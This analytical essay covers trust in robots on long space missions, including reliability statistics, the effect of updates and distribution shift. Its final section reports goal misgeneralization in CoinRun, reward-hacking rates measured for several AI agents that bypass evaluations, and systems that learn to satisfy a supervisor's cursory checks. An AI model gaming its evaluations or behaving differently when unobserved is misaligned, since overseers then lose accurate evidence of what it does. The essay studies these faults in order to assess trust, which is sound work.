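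An engineer who promises to be more careful can slow down and read the label twice. A learned system that makes the same promise will still make errors at the same rate under the same conditions, so its promise means something only if the software already includes a more cautious way of working or somebody changes it. A system that is still learning might improve, but it would need evidence of improvement before it could honestly say so.

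The reason for a failure also affects how trust recovers. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) put 44 students through two simulated military missions lasting about 12 minutes each. A virtual partner led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without causing harm. In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time.

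The explosion lowered ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. All three rose after the partner blamed its sensor. Benevolence returned from 3.1 out of five to its starting level of 3.8, and ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0, still below its starting level of 4.0. When the partner instead said it had chosen the risky route, ability rose from 2.4 to 2.8, integrity stayed about the same, and benevolence fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7.

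The students reacted to the soldier and the robot in much the same way. Kox and colleagues had expected the students to forgive a human's error more readily than a robot's, and to resent a human's choice more. The researchers suggest that the two partners were too alike to produce different reactions, since both were figures on a screen that gave instructions and couldn't hear replies. The virtual soldier, like a robot, also had nothing to lose from an explosion.

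For a spacecraft crew, the fall in benevolence after a choice is useful. A robot that says it took a risk with someone's safety in order to save time has disclosed its priorities, and the crew should trust it less with their safety unless they share those priorities. An apology that brought trust back to its old level would do them harm. (The crew would also want to know whether the explanation was true, because a robot can blame its sensor for a choice.)

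The recovery after the sensor failure is harder to judge. The students rated the partner's ability higher just after learning that the sensor was too weak for the job. In written comments, some distinguished the partner from its sensor, and one noted that the robot based its decisions on what its sensors detected. That distinction is fair to a soldier using a borrowed detector, but it is less useful for a robot with built-in sensors, because a robot that reasons well about bad data will still lead people into explosives.

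A good explanation can help people judge how far to withdraw their trust. If the medical officer learns that the robot misreads labels in dim light, she can stop sending it to the dark end of the ship and keep using it elsewhere. Kox and colleagues asked only for overall ratings, so their results can't show whether the students made such distinctions. Every student also heard an explanation in each mission, so the results don't show how much trust would have returned if the partner had said nothing.

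Designers can also limit the loss of trust after a failure by making the robot more like a person. In de Visser and colleagues' experiment, trust in more humanlike advisers fell less when their advice got worse. Alarcon recommends that engineers find ways to display a system's benevolence, so that its errors damage people's opinion of it less. This would make sense if the crew were likely to abandon a useful robot after one failed errand, but if the robot's performance has declined, a friendly manner could delay their noticing.

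### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also keep relying on a robot after a failure that should have worried them. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went to the wrong room and circled there before finding the right one. While the participants were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The robot, waiting outside, pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit, away from the marked door they had come in by.

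All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the researchers made its failures more obvious. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

This looks like overtrust, and Lee and See would certainly call this reliance misuse, but the participants' conduct doesn't show exactly what they were thinking. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", so they may have assumed that someone had tested it for emergencies, much as a crew might rely on the title "medical assistant". Guiding someone out of a fire is also a different task from guiding them to a meeting, and a building's owners might well take more care over the fire. Some participants probably suspected that the fire was part of the experiment and followed the experimenters' robot.

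The experiment also didn't include a human guide who had got lost in the same way. People might have followed him too, so the result can't show that people overtrust robots more than humans. It does show that a robot's recent failure may not change what people do when they are in a hurry and only the robot is offering directions. A medical officer with a sick patient is in a similar position. The checks that would protect her have to be in place before the emergency, because she probably won't think of them once it has begun.

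### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. People often say they feel warmer towards a human partner but treat a robot the same way. Alarcon describes a drone experiment by Xie and colleagues in which the same software controlled a supposed human partner and a supposed robot. Participants reported more trust in the human but didn't behave differently towards the two. Researchers are therefore likely to find a gap if they ask about care and closeness, but may not if they measure trust in money.

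The human partners differed as well. Alarcon and colleagues put the robot on a desk beside the participant, where it moved and spoke, and put the human in another room. Kox and colleagues put both partners on a screen. Guo had both in the room but made the human follow the robot's rules of conversation, so the human could answer only at set points in a script and lost much of what makes people good company. Each choice was reasonable, but none of the experiments isolated the difference between a human and a robot.

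The experiments also asked for different amounts of contact and put different things at risk.

| Experiment | Contact with the partner | What participants could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Georganta and Ulfert | A written profile | Nothing |
| Schniter and colleagues | An exchange of money | Up to $10 |
| Alarcon and colleagues | A practice round and five rounds of about two minutes each | Part of $50 |
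| Guo | Three rounds of roughly five to seven minutes each | A few minutes spent on the wrong figure |
| Kox and colleagues | Two missions of about 12 minutes each | Nothing, though the explosion startled them |
| Robinette and colleagues | A guided walk and an alarm | Their safety, if they believed in the fire |

People may well reason differently when a mistake could kill them than when it only means losing a toy figure. When nothing is at stake, people can say they trust a robot without taking any risk.

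Chance probably explains some of the rest. With about 20 people in each group, as in the Guo and Kox studies, a simple comparison of the two averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Measuring the same people several times helps to track changes, but it doesn't replace a larger sample. If the true difference between trust in humans and trust in robots is modest, small studies will sometimes find it, often miss it and occasionally find the reverse.

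Most of these experiments hold the partner's behavior constant and change only what the partner is, or what people believe it is. That isolates people's bias, but on a spacecraft the robot and the engineer won't behave alike. *Teamwork and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, separated the effect of the partner's real identity from the effect of people's beliefs about it. In a bomb-disposal simulation, each participant worked with a human and with an AI teammate, and the researchers misled some of them about which was which. People made fewer mistakes, solved more puzzles and rated the team's performance higher with the real human, whatever they believed about their partner. By contrast, in one of the experiments that Schmutz and colleagues reviewed, merely believing that a human partner was an AI made communication seem hard. Both effects are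 probably real, but a robot's poor teamwork will persist even if the crew comes to see that a belief about its partner was mistaken.

### From an hour to several months

Astronauts differ from these participants most obviously in how well they know the robot. Students in a laboratory have usually never encountered it before, so they rely on general ideas about robots. A crew would have trained with its robot and seen it fail many times before launch.

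Experience doesn't necessarily make people more trusting. In the online game with "Michael" and "jdrx894", players who had used robots before and felt confident about using them entrusted less money to robot and AI opponents. In the bomb-disposal study, people who knew more about AI trusted the AI teammate less and the human more, while people who knew little about it did the opposite. Training might therefore correct a crew's overtrust, or make them unwilling to use a robot that could help them. Professionals also consider more than a machine's performance. Alarcon cites research in which pilots' trust in a system that takes over to prevent a crash into the ground depended partly on how benevolent they thought it was.

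The human partners in these experiments were also strangers to the participants, or people they had just met, so the experiments are a fair test of first impressions. The medical officer, however, would be comparing the robot with an engineer she has trained beside for years and has seen do hundreds of things well. If he brings the wrong bag, she may put it down to a bad night. She would need to know the robot in similar detail to tell a passing lapse from a fault, and an hour-long experiment can't show whether people come to know a robot that well.

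Trust repair would also differ from repair in the experiments. Guo's partner failed once, Alarcon and colleagues' runner failed in two rounds, and Kox and colleagues' partner failed once in each mission. At the 85% success rate of the early laboratory trials, a robot that ran five errands a day would fail about 135 times in 180 days. An apology that works after one wrong set of instructions may irritate the crew by the tenth time the robot brings the wrong bag, and may mean nothing to them by the hundredth. The crew would probably stop listening to what the robot says about its failures long before that, and look for a pattern in them instead.

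People who live together also tell each other what they think of the robot. If the engineer keeps saying it is useless, the medical officer may come to distrust it without having seen it fail. If the engineer is fond of it, the medical officer may excuse too many of its failures. Each participant in these experiments judged a partner alone, so the results don't show how a small group forms a shared opinion or what happens when its members disagree.

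A mission simulation, in which a crew lives in a mock-up for weeks, would be a much better place to study this. Researchers could arrange for a familiar crewmate and the robot to make matching mistakes at matching times, then compare how the others treat each of them afterwards. Each simulation could include only a few people, so the researchers would have to repeat it with several crews. They would also have to decide whether to keep the robot's software fixed throughout, because if it changed, the crew would be responding to several slightly different robots.

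## What a record of success proves when the robot changes

A crew that looks for a pattern in its robot's failures builds a track record, a count of successes and failures by one version of the robot under stated conditions. The record matters more for the robot than for the flight engineer, because the crew has fewer other reasons to depend on a robot. But a short record proves little, and even a long one loses much of its value when the robot or its surroundings change.

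### What a run without failures shows

A robot with a true success rate of 85%, the figure from the early laboratory trials, has about a 20% chance of completing ten errands in a row (0.85¹⁰). At five errands a day, a robot that fails about one errand in seven could plausibly go two days without a failure.

If a robot fails each errand with probability *p*, and the errands are independent, it completes *n* of them without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%. With any higher rate, such a clean run would be an even bigger fluke. Solving for *p* gives

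*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Ten clean errands give a bound of 26%, and 100 give about 3%. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean errands, or nearly 20 months at five a day. A single failure along the way would raise the number to about 4,740.

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the robot's later work. Three thousand trips to the same locker in the same light test that trip thoroughly, but they are poor evidence of how the robot will perform other tasks or work in other conditions. The formula also assumes that the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

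Showing that a failure is rare takes far longer runs. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. By the same formula, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match this rate, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report behind the figure, conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Some of the demonstrations they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles.

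Software reliability specialists had met the problem long before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, imagine an observer with no prior opinion of a program who watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

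By the same formula, a robot that has run 1,000 errands without a failure has a 99.5% chance of running tomorrow's five without one. Its chance of running the next 900, or six months' work, without a failure is 53%.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability by less and less, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new average. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

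### The Waymo record

The strongest large record for a machine of this kind comes from Waymo, whose driverless cars carry passengers and rely heavily on machine learning. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly rarer. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

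Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

Waymo needed fewer than 275 million miles to show this. As the company explains in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), minor crashes are much more frequent than severe ones, so their rate becomes clear sooner, and a large difference takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. The record is therefore good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, since human drivers, at the national rate, would cover 56.7 million miles without a death more than half the time.

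The crash data for human drivers also have to be adjusted for road type, vehicle type and unreported crashes, so the result depends partly on how the researchers made those adjustments. And the miles come from a few cities that Waymo chose, so they don't show how the cars would do on an icy mountain road.

Waymo reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At that pace its cars would have passed 275 million miles by the autumn. But the RAND argument rests on "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Strigini points out in an email quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo keeps improving its software and uses its crash data to track the improvement. A succession of software versions drove those miles, so they are better evidence that Waymo's development process works than that the next version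 will be safe.

Waymo runs the same software on many cars, so no single car has to drive all the miles. A robot's makers could do the same. A hundred copies of a frozen robot, each doing five errands a day on the ground, would complete 2,995 errands in six days. Copies of a learning system would become less alike as each learned from its own experiences, so the crew could infer less and less about one copy from another's record.

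### What an update does to the record

Take a robot that has earned its bound of 1 in 1,000, and treat that bound as its actual failure rate. Its makers then send an update. They are 90% sure that the update leaves the failure rate alone, but there is a 10% chance that it raises the rate to 1 in 10. The expected failure rate is now

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

or about 1.1%, eleven times the old bound. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely bad case. Even if the update eliminated every failure in the good case, the expected rate would still be 1%.

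Even a perfect record may justify only 90% confidence in the next update. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone who began with no opinion of it should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last eight updates were all sound would therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth. They also warn that the potential harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", because a repair to one fault can introduce another that is much worse.

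Testing the new version restores some of the lost confidence, and works faster when the possible decline is severe, because the crew is more likely to notice it. A version that fails one time in ten would almost certainly fail at least once in 50 errands, so 50 clean errands bring the expected failure rate back to about 1.06 in 1,000. If the bad case is a rise to 1 in 100 instead, the expected rate before testing is only 1.9 in 1,000, but it takes about 310 clean errands to bring it down to the same 1.06.

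A robot that adjusts itself after every errand never builds up a record for any one version. Most of the adjustments may be tiny, and it would be silly to discard the record of a thousand errands because the robot now closes its fingers slightly sooner. But a small change to software can cause a large change in behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini note that digital systems can respond quite differently to nearly identical inputs, so engineers can't assume, as they often can with a metal beam, that a slightly altered design will perform about as well as the old one.

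### Carrying old evidence forward

Engineers would like to keep using some of the old record, since they usually have reasons to think the new version is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much confidence those reasons justify. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as being 99% sure the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure the new one is no worse. The method then searches all the patterns of belief that fit these statements and reports the most pessimistic prediction.

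| Tests that the new version has passed without failure | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the worst case is that the new version, if it is worse than the old one at all, fails every time. An assessor who is 90% confident that it is no worse must then allow for a failure probability of about 10%, even if the old rate is known for certain to be 1 in 1,000. The first success rules out a version that always fails, and after ten successes the most damaging possibility is a failure rate of roughly one in ten. A modest number of tests is therefore very valuable, provided that the 90% confidence has a sound basis.

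But however many tests the new version passes, the worst case never falls below the 1 in 1,000 that the assessor was willing to claim for the old one, unless she can also justify some probability that both versions are free of faults. That may be possible for a short program that shuts down a reactor, but it seems infeasible for a neural network that recognises medical bags.

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who is certain the new version is no worse than the old one will still be too optimistic if she treats her beliefs about the old version as a cautious starting point and revises them using the new test results. The change to the robot may have turned a terrible system, which testing would have exposed, into a mediocre one that can pass the tests.

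Another remedy is to require less confidence at first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose introducing a system in stages, with each period of safe operation justifying a somewhat larger one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates the idea with aircraft. A type such as the Airbus A320 makes tens of millions of flights, and a test programme of perhaps 1,000 flights can't establish that all of them will be safe. But the tests, together with evidence from the aircraft's development, may give enough confidence for the few aircraft that fly in the first six months. Safe operation in those months then helps to justify the next six.

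A crew could do the same by starting the robot on tasks where a failure would do little harm and extending its duties as its record grows. Someone still bears the risk before there is much evidence that it is acceptable. After each substantial update, the crew would have to take back some of the robot's duties until it had built up a new record, so a robot that gets such updates every week may never be trusted with much. Keeping the old version on board would help, because the crew could go back to it.

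Old evidence is also of limited use when the robot stays the same but its surroundings change, and experience in the new setting counts for more. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a self-driving vehicle has handled 200 scenarios in a new setting without failure. With no record from the old setting, the assessor's confidence in the safety claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%, and further ones add almost nothing.

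### Unfamiliar surroundings and lost skills

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Robot models have a well-known set of simulated handling tasks called LIBERO, on which the best now score above 98%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks after changing one kind of condition at a time, for example by moving the camera or rewording the instruction. It reports these success rates for OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, and for OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning:

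| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes together | 15.6% | 69.6% |

A single average success rate would hide how much OpenVLA-OFT's performance depends on what changes. A new background hardly affects it, but it fails two times out of three when its arm starts from an unfamiliar position, which would happen fairly often in free fall.

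*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90% on the original tasks largely to "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set". A robot could build up a similarly strong record by memorizing the scanner's usual place on the shelf.

Newer models cope much better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares fourteen models on LIBERO-Plus and ranks π0.5 first, at 84.6%. The paper's own model uses a planner to rewrite instructions in a standard form, so a change of wording never reaches the part that moves the arm. It still has trouble when objects are in places its training didn't cover. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* had reported 87.8% for its model on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks.

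The failure rate rises from 1.8% in the original conditions to 12.2% in the changed ones, nearly sevenfold. If one task in five took place in changed conditions, the overall failure rate would be about 3.9%, more than twice what the original test suggested. These tests simulated one robot arm at a table, so the figures won't carry over to a spacecraft, but they show why a failure rate means little without a description of the conditions. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability varies considerably from one user to another. They added that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

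One way to handle distribution shift is to let the robot learn from the new conditions on board, but it can lose old skills in the process. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and many tasks share the same weights. Training that adjusts them to improve one task can sharply worsen performance on another, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a robot that handles soft food packages for a month may start gripping everything gently, and drop the scanner the next time someone asks for it.

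Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or by training a separate part of the network for each new skill. None of these methods guarantees that the robot will keep an old skill. The LIBERO-Plus results above don't measure forgetting, because they come from models that had stopped learning. To detect it, a crew would have to have the robot repeat a fixed set of old errands at intervals. The set would need to include errands the robot rarely does in normal life, such as fetching emergency equipment, because it has the most time to forget those.

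### A better robot and a worse team

An update can also do harm even if the robot performs no worse on average, because people have learned when to rely on it and when to check it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a system is dependable for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but its errors now occur with elderly patients, and she continues to trust it for them when she shouldn't.

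Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's advice would also earn nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on boxes that were both blue and square.

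After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some boxes that it had previously got right. Workers with the compatible update did better than before, while those with the incompatible one did worse than if there had been no update, since they had to relearn when to accept Marvin's advice.

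The payments made this result more likely. A worker who always knew when Marvin was right would earn 3.2 cents a box before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 boxes. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents. A more accurate but less familiar system might easily be worth the confusion where errors are minor. Many errors on a spacecraft are serious, so the game's payments are a fair imitation of the medical officer's position.

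Bansal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary retraining produces new errors. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200. The new version was better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, but its compatibility score was only 40%. A first version trained on 200 examples is an extreme starting point, but the scores for other combinations of model and task were still only 53% to 76%.

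The usual training penalty counts all errors alike. The proposed remedy adds a second penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right, multiplied by a weight the developer chooses. A small weight helps the new version keep more of the old successes with little loss of accuracy, but a large one begins to sacrifice real improvements.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this by fitting the update to each user, on the grounds that a new error matters only to someone who would have relied on the old version in that case. In one test, choosing the best method for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, with gains ranging from about 4% to 60%. The "users" in that test were groups of data records, such as husbands and wives, rather than people working with a machine. A crew of four shares one robot, so an update that suits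 the medical officer may surprise the engineer. It is probably safer to limit new errors for the whole crew, and to tell them which errands the new version does differently before they next rely on it.

### Putting a checked part around a learned one

If the learned part of a robot keeps changing, engineers can try to make safety depend on a part that doesn't. An Astrobee robot on the space station demonstrated this in February 2025. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a neural network to help plan the robot's flights, but the network did not determine the final plans.

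Astrobee's planner was a solver, a program that starts with a rough path and improves it step by step until it meets constraints such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles and staying within the robot's speed and thrust limits. The solver normally starts from a straight line. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to propose a better starting path, using about 13,000 paths that the solver had already computed on the ground. The solver still had to turn each proposal into a path that met the constraints.

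The robot flew 18 trajectories on the station, each once with the straight line and once with the learned guess. The average planning effort was as follows:

| Type of flight | Solver steps from a straight line | Solver steps from the learned guess | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving without turning | 2,096 | 2,357 | 8.3 s, then 8.9 s |
| Turning | 634 | 254 | 2.6 s, then 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | 14.3 s, then 7.0 s |
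| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 11.2 s, then 12.7 s |

So the network cut planning effort by 50 to 60% where the problem was hard and familiar. With unfamiliar obstacles it usually proposed a path that broke the constraints, sometimes straight through the obstacle, and the solver had to repair it. Distribution shift cost the robot about a second and a half of planning, where an unchecked network might have caused a collision. (The obstacles were virtual, and people on the ground stood ready to take over.)

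This arrangement also keeps part of the track record valid. Engineers can replace the network every week without changing the solver, so the evidence about the solver still applies. If a checking program misses one unsafe movement in 1,000, no more than one in 1,000 movements would get through even if the network proposed only unsafe ones. But the miss rate could rise if a new version of the network proposes kinds of unsafe movement that the checker is worse at catching.

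A check of this kind can enforce only what engineers can write down and the robot can measure. Clearance and speed are easy to write down, but the solver's clearances were only as accurate as Astrobee's estimate of its own position. That estimate drifted in parts of the station with few visual features, and the team had to add a way to abort the flight. There is no similar formula for whether a patient looks worse. Some of the robot's other duties could still have a simple check. For example, the robot could read the barcode on a bag and compare it with the one for the scanner, and the medical officer would learn of a wrong bag before it left the locker.

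For critical software in general, Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting the safety functions in separate, simple parts and designing the surroundings so that no complex part has to be extremely reliable. For the robot, that might mean limiting the force of its arms and keeping a second scanner within the medical officer's reach.

### Why people need fewer trials

The flight engineer also changes as he learns, gets tired and forgets, but nobody counts 2,995 errands before relying on him. Even the 2,000 flight hours that some NASA candidates have prove little on their own. If those hours were free of accidents, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate would still be 1.5 per 1,000 hours, which no airline would accept.

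Confidence beyond what a record supports has to come from other knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short test can produce great confidence only in someone who already had strong grounds for it. An observer who will test for just 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe in the million hours before the test starts. We have grounds for such a belief about people. A driving test takes less than an hour, and the people who pass it go on to have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. The examiner checks only that the candidate drives like other drivers, whose enormous record provides the evidence for that rate.

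Experience with earlier trainees greatly changes what a few successes tell us about a new one. If 95% of earlier trainees failed at a task once in 1,000 times and the other 5% failed once in five, a new trainee who succeeds ten times in a row almost certainly belongs to the first group, and his expected failure rate is about 0.2%. For a machine we knew nothing about beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 8.3% chance of failure on the next trial after the same ten successes.

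People also tend to fail in ways that other people can foresee. A tired engineer usually gets slower and clumsier before he becomes dangerous, and learning to repair a new pump is unlikely to make him forget what a scanner looks like. This predictability has limits, since skills fade and even the experienced crew of flight 173 ran out of fuel. The case for trusting people after few trials is that we know roughly how they fail and have designed crews and procedures to account for it.

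Part of this reasoning can apply to robots. Zhao, Robu and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that knowledge gained before road testing could bring substantial advantages if a vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety. The checked solver on Astrobee provides that kind of knowledge. A record of success with similar robots would also help, but someone has to show that the new robot is similar. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity for software, and two neural networks with the same design may have learned different things.

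A robot that learns on board should be compared with other robots that have learned this way for months. None exist yet, but engineers could create them in simulation. They could start many copies from the same version, give each a different seven months of errands, and then test whether any had got worse. Each copy's whole history of learning then counts as one trial, so the formula for clean runs applies. If none of 59 copies got worse, the upper bound on the chance that another would is 5%, and with 299 copies it is 1%.

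In the earlier example, where a bad change raised the failure rate to 1 in 10, a 1% chance of such a change would still raise the expected rate to about 2 in 1,000, twice the original. Each copy would also need perhaps 50 errands at the end to show it was sound, so testing 299 copies would take about 15,000 errands, which is feasible on computers. But the simulated months would have to resemble the real ones. If the robot had experiences on the ship that none of the copies had met, the bound would no longer apply.

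## What can be known of a robot's aims

A robot's success at errands in a mock-up is evidence of how it will perform on the ship only if it behaves the same way when the stakes are real and nobody is checking. The medical officer relies on the flight engineer's benevolence and integrity for this consistency. She expects him to want the patient to recover, and to do the job properly when she isn't looking. A robot may not want anything, but it can have an aim in the sense of a result its behaviour keeps bringing about as circumstances change. The crew needs that result to be the one they asked for.

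### The agent that ran past the coin

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether the system learns from examples or from a reward. Several different aims may lead to behaviour that scores equally well, so engineers can't tell from the score which aim the system has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earned ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies.

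Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in conditions that differ from those in training but uses them for the wrong goal. The crew will notice if a robot loses its skill and freezes in an unfamiliar corridor, but a robot that moves competently towards the wrong result is harder to spot and can do more harm.

Bayes' rule shows why a longer record wouldn't have helped. After someone has watched the agent's conduct *τ*, the probability that it has aim *R* is

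P(*R* | *τ*) ∝ P(*τ* | *R*) × P(*R*)

where P(*R*) is the probability the observer gave that aim beforehand. In the training levels, an agent after the coin and an agent after the right-hand wall would make the same moves. P(*τ* | *R*) is then equal for both aims, and the odds between them stay where they started, whether the observer watches one level or a million. A few levels with the coin somewhere else would separate them.

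Even then, a success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the misplaced coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time. The 59% therefore doesn't show that the agent usually wanted the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. The small advantage over the baseline may only reflect better dodging.

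Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a substitute aim when it is easier to learn than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent earned points only for opening chests with keys, and it trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. A robot trained where charging points were scarce might likewise keep topping up its battery while an astronaut waited.

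More varied training greatly reduced the fault, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the researchers knew which substitute aim the training had to rule out. Nobody can list in advance all the substitutes that might be learned by a robot that fetches, lifts, reports and answers questions.

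Current software agents show a related fault called reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the start-up Gray Swan that found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates differ so much that it makes little sense to trust or distrust AI agents as a class. Google is NASA's partner, so NASA would want to know the rate for whichever model its robot runs.

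A robot can also learn to aim for human approval instead of the intended goal. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, writes that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task". If trainers reward robots whenever the medical officer confirms that an errand is complete, one robot might learn to bring a working scanner, and another to bring something she will accept without looking closely. Both would earn the same reward as long as she was too busy to open the case.

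### Competence and alignment

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that trust in an AI assistant is justified only if the assistant is both competent and aligned. Competence means that it can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment means that it fits the user's values and interests, and it covers both benevolence and integrity. Neither is likely unless the developer has the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to build one that serves the user. For the crew's robot, these conditions call for four kinds of evidence:

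| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Success rates for each task, in conditions like those on board | What it does when finishing the task would harm someone, or when nobody seems to be watching |
| Its developer | How well its earlier versions and updates worked | What it rewards in training, what it stands to gain, and whether it reports failures |

The 85% success rate with a medical bag belongs in the first box, and raising it would not fill the other three. A high competence score can't make up for poor alignment either, because greater capability makes a misaligned system better at reaching the wrong result.

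Alignment can fail by accident or by design. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns from a forum where non-experts discuss their symptoms, and so gives convincing but unsafe advice that its makers never intended. They also imagine a travel assistant whose makers intend it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for preferential treatment. All six researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, to which the second worry applies as much as to any other developer.

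The argument is philosophical and concerns assistants that didn't yet exist in 2024. It also leaves a problem for crews, because "the user" is several parties. A patient may want privacy, while the medical officer wants the patient's readings and the space agency wants the work schedule kept. A robot aligned with one of them could act against another, so someone has to set the order of priority before anyone can test whether the robot follows it.

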